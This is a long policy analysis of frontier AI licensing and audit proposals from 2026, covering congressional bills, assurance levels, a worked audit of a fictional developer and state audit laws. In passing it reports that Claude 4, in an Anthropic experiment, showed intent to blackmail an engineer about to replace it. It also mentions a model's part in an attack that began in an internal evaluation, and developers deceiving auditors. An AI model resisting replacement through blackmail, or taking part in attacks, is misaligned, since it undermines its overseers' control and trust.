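The claim about irreversible harm is the easiest to defend. If a model helps someone make a contagious pathogen, suing the developer afterwards won't undo the deaths, and Khan makes the same point against relying on liability for catastrophes. But much of the danger from a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own servers) can be stopped after release, as Anthropic showed when it switched off two models for all its customers. For hosted models, a fast emergency stop order might achieve most of what a licence would, with less burden. Supporters of licensing can reply that a stop order comes too late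 for the first victims, and that users may already have saved the dangerous instructions.

Open-weight models strengthen the case for licensing because a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the only effective time to refuse a release is before publication. They also weaken it, because an American licence would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model. A delay could still be useful, because hospitals and power companies could use the American model to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. The June order is partly based on this idea and provides for early access by defenders of critical infrastructure.

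Testers can check whether a model finds exploitable flaws in a browser, but Khan notes that they have no accepted way to measure loss of control or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A regulator would therefore have to guess whether a model poses these dangers. Supporters of licensing can respond that an authority could begin with cyberattacks and biological weapons, where tests are better, and add other risks later.

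Release may also be the wrong moment to check a model. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, had just been through CAISI's tests. Requiring a licence for public release would not have prevented the attack. Licensing internal use as well could address this, but officials would then be supervising a company's daily research, which is much more intrusive.

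How well an authority would judge depends partly on how common dangerous models are. Suppose that one new model in 50 would cause a catastrophe if released, and that officials stop 80% of the dangerous models and mistakenly stop 10% of the safe ones. Out of 50 models, they would on average stop 0.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, or about six safe models for each catastrophe prevented, which almost anyone would accept. If only one model in 5,000 were dangerous, they would stop about 625 safe models per catastrophe prevented. At $200 million per mistaken refusal, preventing one catastrophe would cost $125 billion. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why people who disagree about the risk will tend to disagree about licensing, even if they trust the testers equally.

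A more practical concern is that CAISI might lack the staff and money for the job. It would have to recruit from a small group of experts whom developers can pay far more, and Khan points out that a draft House bill implied a budget of only about $100 million a year. Many recruits would come from the companies they were judging and might want to go back. The government could raise salaries to attract experts and impose waiting periods before officials return to industry, but the waiting periods would make the jobs less attractive.

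The June restrictions lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI, which doesn't support the more alarming predictions about delay. But they were improvised for a few models and had the attention of senior officials, so a routine system could easily be slower. A legal deadline would protect developers, but it would have the same problem as OpenAI's proposal.

Large companies can absorb delays and legal fees more easily than small ones. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would limit its proposed duties to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but the duties would still burden a start-up just as it became a serious competitor, which Khan compares to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. At that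 stage, cheaper government-run tests would help more than an exemption.

The objection about political misuse is probably the strongest, and events in June supported it. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence settles whether this was the motive, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the order and its reasons were secret. Supporters of licensing answer that written rules would have made favouritism harder. Anthropic's framework suggests several, such as requiring the agency to go to court, limiting it to listed violations and holding models of equal capability to the same standard.

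That answer works only if the rules are fairly specific. A statute that let officials refuse any model they considered "unsafe" would leave them as much discretion as they had in June, and it would remove the argument that they were exceeding their legal authority. Anthropic's safeguards would reduce that risk, but they would also make it harder to stop a model that was dangerous in a way nobody had listed.

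### Proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, legislators had put forward everything from general principles to a ban.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Control over release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | power to block, with court review | talks stalled in September; no public text |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | testing and standards; enforcement undecided | principles published in October |
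| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | power to block, plus emergency orders | discussion draft, December |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | approval needed before release | introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | power to block | revised version published |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | ban | introduced in September |

The Senate draft combined a power to block releases with a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies would have to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable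 steps. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By September 29 it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Under her framework, the federal standards body, NIST, would set safety standards, government and outside groups would do "continuous" testing, and audits would confirm compliance. Systems with dangerous capabilities would get closer review. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who left the enforcement mechanism to later discussions but mentioned civil or criminal penalties. The framework therefore doesn't commit Cantwell to licensing or even to a power to block releases.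 It matters more now because Cantwell may return as the committee's chair after the Democratic victory in November.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which would in effect let CAISI prohibit fully automated AI research. The secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

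Hashim and colleagues identify Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as the only full licensing system among the December bills. It would rely on independent organisations, not government staff, to verify models. The SAFE AI Act is formally closer to a power to block releases, though it could work like a licence if slow evaluations delayed a model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also allow the government to block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

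The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill's definition would cover existing systems. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote in September. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which resembles the power the SAFE AI Act would give CAISI. A full ban is unlikely to pass soon, but the narrower ban could attract people who would never support the full one.

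### How much agreement licensing commands

In principle, more people seem to support giving somebody the power to stop a dangerous model than requiring developers to get permission for each release. Public polls suggest this, although the question closest to licensing combined it with other safety measures. Anthropic accepts that governments should have some way to block or deter unsafe releases, while OpenAI wants testing without a veto. The administration rejects mandatory licensing in its order, and the experts surveyed in 2023 were not asked to rate it.

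Agreement on legislative text is much weaker. No state has enacted a licensing law, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor. President Trump could veto any of the three.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the government's restrictions in June. That is weak evidence of agreement, because Anthropic was under a legal order that it disputed and OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Still, the federal government has already controlled releases without a licensing law, whereas Illinois has an audit law that no developer has to follow until 2028.

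## What an audit of a frontier AI developer is

An auditor checks something and reports the result, but other people decide what to do about it, so an auditor has much less power than a licensing authority. "Audit" can mean almost any kind of checking. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people often use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and that the words could lose their meaning. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Such a broad term is convenient in a survey of bills, but a developer that promises "third-party assessment" could mean two weeks of testing or a year-long inspection.

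### The parts of an audit

The most detailed definition comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent outsiders to verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". An audit in this sense has five parts:

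1. An independent party does the work. It has no direct financial stake in the developer, and its fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. It examines a definite subject, such as one model's safeguards or the whole company.
3. It compares the subject with a standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the developer's own safety framework.
4. It sees evidence that the public can't, such as internal test results, records of decisions, and versions of the model without safeguards.
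5. It reports a conclusion, with its reasons and the limits of the work.

The standard is the least developed part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written detailed criteria for frontier AI that everyone accepts, so auditors will often have to rely on the company's own framework. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would probably gain business if audits spread. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, though it matters less for the definition.

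The industry prefers a narrower term, "third-party assessment". The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outsiders who confirm a developer's own tests, test a model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. It explicitly excludes broader auditing practices and checks on legal compliance. The assessors examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, but not how the company makes decisions. In the Forum's view, they should get only the information they need, and the developer chooses when to involve them and how deeply.

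Some of this work isn't auditing under the broader definition. A virologist who designs a test for a developer, for example, is helping the company rather than checking it. A company could therefore support third-party assessments and oppose mandatory audits without contradicting itself. The forum's caution is partly self-interested, since its members are the companies that would face audits, but the forum is also right that few outside organisations can do this work securely.

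### Evaluations, red-teaming and other relatives

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for almost any analysis of a system or company, but the word more often means a test of a model. Such a test establishes a fact, for example that a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly. An auditor uses facts like this to judge, for instance, whether the developer should have added safeguards at that score.

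In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood, criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for treating these two jobs as one. Buck argues that generating facts and analysing evidence probably require different skills. For example, people who test a company's computer security don't need to work for the organisation that judges its overall risk. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial answer: a lead auditor can hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Buck also expects most of the relevant facts to come from the company. That is realistic, but an auditor who generates no facts has to take the company's word for all of them, so some spot checks seem necessary.

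Red-teaming is one of the methods an auditor can use. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because the attackers may not have been skilled enough. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even expert teams can miss new methods of attack.

A company's internal auditors may know it far better than any outsider. But because the company pays their salaries, Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent, even when they work separately from the product teams. The forum is less strict, and its report on third parties allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out one kind of assessment.

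Government testing is closer to an audit, since CAISI is independent of the developers and has access to versions of their models that the public doesn't. But it mostly tests models rather than examining the developers' decisions. Brundage and colleagues would allow government bodies to audit, but they want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They share the worry about government staffing, and they also argue that no single institution should have too much power over AI. The improvised restrictions of June 2026 lend some support to the argument about power.

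An audit can lead to a certificate, which shows customers that a company or product met a standard, usually without giving the reasons. For example, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic holds a certificate for the information security standard ISO 27001. Certificates work best for things that change slowly, but AI products can change every week. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse automatically when a model or its safeguards change in an important way.

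### Three hard cases

Suppose a university laboratory spends a month trying to get dangerous instructions out of a public chatbot. The laboratory is independent, can compare the results with the company's published policy, and is free to publish them. But it can't find out whether the company already knew about a weakness, or whether staff use a more dangerous version internally. This is a valuable outside assessment but not an audit. The distinction is less clear for open-weight models because outsiders can study the weights, but the company's training records and decisions remain private.

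A consultant who checks only whether a company followed its safety framework is harder to classify. Homewood and colleagues call this work a "compliance review". They avoid the word "audit" because audits tend to be more formal and to give more confidence, and because "compliance audit" usually refers to legal duties. Under the broader definition, the work is arguably a narrow audit if the consultant sees internal evidence. Reading only public documents and organisation charts, the minimal option Homewood and colleagues describe, would not be an audit. The difference between voluntary and legal duties is also fading, because the state laws penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

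The third case is an evaluator with excellent access whose contract lets the company block publication. If the company's directors commissioned the work and receive the full report, it can serve as an audit for them. It is of much less use to the public, even if the company does publish a favourable report. Suppose evaluators wrongly approve an unsafe system one time in five, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can bury unfavourable reports could hire five evaluators in turn, and the probability that at least one would approve the system is

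1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67.

SecureBio, an independent organisation that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risks before its release, lets developers see its reports before publication. They can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These sensible rules don't remove all pressure on evaluators, since one that embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model.

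### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can examine one part of a company correctly and still mislead people about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", and it can happen with each of the main subjects of an audit.

The most obvious subject of an audit is the *model*, meaning what it can do and tends to do. But a developer has many models at a time, including versions for research and for particular customers, and the one it offers for audit may be the best behaved.

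An auditor can also examine the *safeguards* around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A small change to a filter can make earlier test results obsolete. Safeguards that each work on their own can still fail in combination, for example when somebody splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions and sends them from several accounts.

The *security of the weights* requires a different kind of expertise. A company that protects its public product well may still protect its training servers badly. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

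A model often has broader permissions in internal use than in the public product. An audit limited to released products would not have covered the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Finally, an auditor can examine the *organisation's decisions*: who can stop a release, whether anyone has overruled them, and whether employees feel able to object. Most of the evidence comes from meeting minutes, messages and interviews.

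Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover all of this collectively and to focus mainly on the company. They also want auditors to check how a company uses its computing hardware, because unexplained use could reveal an undisclosed training run. They include a broader range of risks than the state laws do, including self-harm and emotional dependence on chatbots.

The argument about abstraction errors is convincing, but an audit of a whole company costs more and is more intrusive. Its conclusion is also harder to test, because "this company manages its risks well" is much vaguer than "this filter stops 99% of attacks". A narrow audit seems respectable if its title and summary make its limits obvious.

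### Compliance and adequacy

A *compliance audit* checks whether the company did what it said it would do. An *adequacy audit* checks whether what it did was enough to control the risk. A company that carefully follows a weak framework can pass the first and fail the second, and one that breaks a very strict framework in a way that hardly affects the risk can do the reverse.

Compliance is easier to judge, but it still requires interpretation. If a framework promises "thorough testing before release", a reviewer applying those words directly would have to decide how much testing counts as thorough, which is partly a judgement about adequacy. Homewood and colleagues also describe two more structured methods. The reviewer could translate the framework into a list of specific controls, such as "a biologist approved the test plan", and check whether each is in place, or could rate how well developed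 each of the company's processes is. A list of controls gives clearer answers, but it also makes it easier for a company to meet every item without serving the framework's purpose.

An adequacy auditor needs a view about how much risk is acceptable and which precautions work, and experts disagree about both. The argument for auditing adequacy anyway is that checking only compliance rewards companies for promising very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release. Because an auditor could verify this claim and learn almost nothing, they want audits to include outside standards as well as the company's own claims.

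The Frontier Model Forum's "holistic review" falls in between. The reviewer assesses whether the company's evidence supports its own conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. The reviewer could reject the company's reasoning without proposing a different limit on risk, for example because the company had treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

### The AI Assurance Levels

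Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Access | Duration | Cost | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | most of what the company says about itself |
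| AAL-2 (moderate) | some of the model's inner workings; extensive internal records; staff from several departments | at least several months | $1 million or more | that the samples are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | all models, weights, training data and decisions | several years | several million dollars a year | that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
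| AAL-4 (very high) | everything, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | continuous | several million dollars a year | that nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps in a company's documents. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can also find negligence or cherry-picked test results. Catching most deliberate concealment would take an AAL-3 audit. AAL-4 is for situations where neither side trusts the other at all, such as an agreement between the US and China.

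Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this group could include, for example, any company whose best system came within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They were much less certain about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

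Cost is a weak objection to the lower levels. A $1 million audit, like the $1 million penalty in the state laws, would be a tiny expense for a large frontier developer, although the developer's staff would also have to spend time on it.

A better objection is that AAL-1 may not deserve the name "audit". Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not accept such limited work as an audit. They are also slightly inconsistent in writing that frontier AI auditing "does not yet exist" while counting a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first AAL-1 audits. The label matters because people tend to think an audit rules out fraud, which an AAL-1 audit does not do. Printing the level on the report helps only readers who know what the level means.

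### One claim at two levels

Larkfield, a fictional developer, makes two promises about biological weapons in its safety framework. Before releasing a model that could seriously help someone make such a weapon, Larkfield will ensure that its safeguards stop at least 99% of skilled attempts to get that help. It will also retest the safeguards after every significant change. Larkfield announces that its safeguards meet the 99% threshold and hires an auditor to check.

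**Scoping.** The framework doesn't define an attempt or specify which versions of the model it covers. The auditor defines an attempt as one conversation in which a trained attacker seeks help with a listed step in making a weapon. Three biologists will judge whether the answer was useful. The auditor records these choices before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Theft of the weights is outside the scope, and the auditor will have to disclose this in the report.

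**Access.** For an AAL-1 audit, Larkfield provides the public version of the model, a version without filters, a summary of the safeguards, and signed statements about its procedures. Auditors need the unfiltered version to tell whether the safeguards work, because a model that lacked information about pathogens would also give no useful answers. If the unfiltered version helps the attackers and the public version doesn't, the difference is due to the safeguards.

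For an AAL-2 audit, Larkfield also provides test logs, decision records and access to staff from several teams. The auditors read the most sensitive files on Larkfield's computers in its offices. That precaution is reasonable, since a study cited by Homewood and colleagues found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

**Sampling and testing.** The auditor makes 500 attempts, using a private collection of attacks in several languages. It keeps the collection secret so that Larkfield can't train the model to resist those particular attacks. One attempt produces a useful answer, so the safeguards stopped 99.8%. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no more than one failure would be

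0.99^500 + 500 × 0.01 × 0.99^499 ≈ 0.04.

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the public version meets the threshold against this kind of attack, though a real attacker might know a more effective one.

An AAL-1 audit would more or less stop here, after a few interviews about who is responsible for what. The auditor could conclude that the safeguards on one version performed as Larkfield claimed during three weeks of testing, but not that other versions were equally safe or that Larkfield had kept its promise to retest.

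At AAL-2, the auditor spends another four months on the claim. It repeats some of Larkfield's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one that customers actually use. It also looks at the 40 significant changes that Larkfield made to the safeguards during the year. Suppose that Larkfield failed to retest after three of them. A random sample of eight changes would miss all three with a probability of

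(32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.50.

The auditor checks 20 changes and finds two with no record of a retest. A sample of 20 would miss such changes only about 12% of the time.

In an interview, an engineer tells the auditor that drug companies use a version with a weaker filter, because the normal filter kept blocking legitimate research. The developer had left this version out of the audit by oversight, not to hide it. The auditor tests it and gets 30 useful answers in 500 attempts, a failure rate of 6%.

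*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides an interview protocol and a report template that auditors can use. Kim and colleagues tried them on systems including a public agency's tool for allocating resources, and found early evidence that the method can identify problems specific to one system, though a frontier developer is a much larger subject to audit.

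**Findings and company response.** The draft report concludes that the public version meets the threshold, that the drug companies' version doesn't, and that Larkfield twice failed to retest. Larkfield produces the missing record for one of the retests, and the auditor corrects the draft. Larkfield also argues that the drug companies account for only 2% of attempts, so its overall failure rate is

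0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 6% ≈ 0.3%,

comfortably below 1%. But the framework promises a safe threshold for each model that Larkfield releases, not an average, so the auditor keeps the finding and prints Larkfield's objection beside it. The auditor recommends that Larkfield either strengthen the filter or openly amend its framework to allow an exception for vetted customers.

Larkfield's directors get the full audit report. The public gets a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The summary leaves out the attacks that worked, so readers have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't see. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but doesn't mean it as an insult, and it is hard to avoid when the evidence would help someone build a weapon. The summary also states that its conclusions lapse if Larkfield changes the filters significantly.

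Even at AAL-2, the auditor could have missed a version that Larkfield deliberately concealed. The audit so far has covered only compliance. An adequacy auditor would also ask whether a 1% failure rate is low enough, given that attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, 100 attempts against safeguards that only just meet the threshold have a 63% chance of producing at least one useful answer (1 − 0.99^100). At the public version's measured rate of 0.2%, the chance is still 18%. Larkfield might reply that it closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, in which case the auditor should test how quickly it does so and how easily an attacker can open a new account.

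## Why people who disagree about AI risk support audits

Larkfield's auditor could report that one of the company's filters was too weak, but couldn't stop Larkfield from selling the model. Many people like this combination of close inspection and limited power. By the autumn of 2026, supporters of mandatory audits included OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants one set of national AI rules. Legislators have been less consistent. California and New York legislators dropped audit clauses from their bills, but Illinois legislators then passed an audit requirement almost unanimously.

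### The argument and its weak points

Most supporters rely on some version of an argument with four premises:

1. Developers know things about their models and their own conduct that outsiders can't check.
2. Developers' own reports aren't enough, because developers gain from favourable ones.
3. An independent party with access to private information can close part of the gap.
4. An audit costs less than licensing and leaves the decision to release a model with the developer.

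If all four are true, a government that wants more than promises but isn't ready to license models has a good reason to require audits.

The claim that developers have private knowledge is the easiest to defend. A company knows whether it ran a promised test, what the result was, and whether a manager overruled staff who wanted to delay a release, and outsiders usually can't find out. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, a California Assembly committee repeated a comparison with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison is weaker for the largest questions, such as whether a model might one day escape human control, because developers don't fully know the answers either, so an auditor would have less to uncover.

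Self-reporting has a better record than critics sometimes admit. Anthropic's own report on Claude 4, later cited in a California Assembly analysis, described an experiment in which the model showed an intent to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. SB 53 also penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, so one could argue that fines are enough to keep companies honest.

However, a fine deters a company only if somebody is likely to discover the lie. Suppose that exaggerating a model's safety earns a company an extra $5 million, the fine is $1 million, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected fine is $100,000. An audit that raised the chance of discovery to 60% would raise the expected fine to $600,000, which is still much less than the gain, so most of the deterrence would have to come from bad publicity. A company can also mislead people without lying, by choosing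 which results to emphasise. Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53 that without the law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes.

The premise about independent auditors is the weakest. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but it also calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite a similar warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They add that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Auditors can therefore be more confident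 about weak models than about frontier models, which are by definition the most capable.

Developers can also make an auditor's job harder by deceiving the auditor. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this "Volkswagen problem" on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare. The name refers to the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. A developer could similarly show its auditor a safer model than the one its customers use.

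Supporters can reply that audits need to close only part of the gap for the premise to hold. An auditor can check whether Larkfield retested its safeguards after changing them without a mature science of AI risk. This is a good reply, but it applies to a narrower kind of audit than many supporters have in mind. The argument is strong for audits that check whether a company kept its promises, but considerably weaker for audits meant to establish whether a model is safe.

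Critics on opposite sides object to the premise about cost and power. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, calling the state's audit requirement "all liability and no standard". The complaint has some merit, because an auditor who interprets a vague promise strictly could expose a developer to a penalty for breaking its own framework. People who want stronger rules object that an audit decides too little. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls a federal audit bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent. Without such records, an auditor who arrives a year after a decision can inspect only what the company chose to write down.

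### Supporting audits with different views of the risk

Two people can both support audits even if their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 100. In the following example, all the figures are invented except the cost of an audit, which is roughly the $1 million estimated for a moderate level of assurance. Suppose a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage. A pessimist puts its probability at 2% a year and an optimist at 0.02%. Both believe that annual audits of five developers would prevent one catastrophe in 20, and that licensing would prevent six in 20 but cost $2 billion a year in delays.

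| | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit, according to the pessimist | Yearly benefit, according to the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | $5 million | 0.02 × 0.05 × $500 billion = $500 million | 0.0002 × 0.05 × $500 billion = $5 million |
| Licensing | $2 billion | 0.02 × 0.3 × $500 billion = $3 billion | 0.0002 × 0.3 × $500 billion = $30 million |

The pessimist should want either audits or licensing, and perhaps both. The optimist should reject licensing, which costs about 67 times what it is worth to them. Audits just break even for the optimist, so a small additional benefit, such as greater customer trust, would justify them.

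The example depends more on how effective audits are than on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks auditors will find nothing useful should oppose paying for audits, however worried they are about AI. Audits could also do harm if clean reports made officials complacent. If complacency raised the risk by 1% of its current level and audits had no other effect, the pessimist would count a loss of $100 million a year and the optimist only $1 million. False reassurance should therefore bother the most worried people most, and safety advocates do seem to be the main group complaining that audits are too weak.

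Supporters of audits hold a similarly wide range of views. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international treaty that would include audits of models, security and governance, and allow government institutes to pause AI development. Obernolte's stated aims include protecting Americans from catastrophic risk and keeping the US ahead in AI.

### What each group wants from an audit

Developers emphasise practical benefits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists second opinions, specialist knowledge and extra capacity during busy periods of testing. A favourable report from an outsider is also more credible than a company's own. If the law requires audits, competitors that would rather not pay for outside checks have to pay too. Anthropic praised SB 53's disclosure rules for a similar reason, saying they create a level playing field.

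OpenAI has been the most explicit about wanting similar rules everywhere. One of its representatives told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The company calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would find it hard to avoid rules that all three shared.

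Companies that support audits to avoid heavier regulation may not say so, but there is some indirect evidence of this motive. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which suggests that the company was comparing the bill with a tougher alternative as well as with no law.

Safety advocates tend to see audits as a first step. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework perfectly and still release something dangerous. He wants outsiders to eventually judge whether models are ready for release. For now, a developer that hopes audits will prevent that kind of review can support the same bill.

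National security officials fit the pattern less well, because they mostly want the government to do the checking. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and for the government to lead in evaluating national security risks. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked about releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The administration responded with voluntary testing at CAISI and did not require private audits. These officials agree that developers shouldn't be the only ones to test their models, but that isn't enough to count them as supporters of an audit mandate.

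People who favour private governance support audits because they can work without a large regulator. Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded an institute that promotes frontier AI audits, discusses insurance, procurement and investor pressure as ways to spread audits. For example, an insurer can't easily price a policy for a developer whose safeguards it can't see, so it might offer a discount for a good audit report. A government department or a hospital could also refuse to buy from an unaudited developer.

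The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that check large companies' books. It argues that auditors have a reputation to protect, since Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company that concealed its losses. But Andersen also had a reputation to protect, and it still approved the accounts. In Europe, the think tank interface wants public grants and competitions to help create a market for outside assessments. It cites an estimate, of obvious interest to anyone who hopes to sell audits, that AI assurance could be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030.

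Civil rights and consumer groups are familiar with audits that look for bias in software, such as the checks of automated hiring tools that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) cites as an existing kind of AI assurance. *Going pro* describes current assurance practice as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, reported on a workshop with Stanford and MIT where experts wanted outside evaluators to have legal protection and standard methods. The workshop report lists biological weapons, biased decisions and fake intimate images among the dangers. The Illinois law covers only biological weapons from this list, so a group that supports audits mainly to prevent discrimination would gain very little from it.

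### How audit clauses disappeared in 2025

| Text | Audit or outside evaluation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | auditor to check compliance | governor vetoed the bill in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, New York | audit duty in an early version | missing from the final law |
| SB 53, California | audits from 2030, added in July 2025 | legislators removed them in September 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | outside evaluations of models | kept, with exceptions |
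| SB 315, Illinois | yearly audit from 2028 | enacted in July 2026 |
| H.B. 4668, Michigan | outside audit or evaluation | bill still pending |

In a July 2025 analysis of California's SB 53, a legislative committee noted that New York's bill included audits and that the governor's expert group had recommended independent evaluation. It called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills. The committee then added an audit requirement to SB 53 and approved the bill 10 to 0. Amendments on September 5 removed the requirement, along with higher penalties and several other provisions. In its next analysis, the committee listed this removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

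According to the analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) would have accepted it with further amendments. The analysis doesn't show who asked for the audits to be removed, or why. It quotes a letter from the last three groups, but they sent it after the removal and complained about other things. One complaint was that reports to the state could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and the same objection would apply to showing that information to an auditor.

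The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who was responsible (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the changes came from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer". At the committee hearing on September 11, Wiener listed the main amendments but didn't mention audits, and neither did anyone else, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Industry pressure probably played a large part, but the public record doesn't show that it was the only cause.

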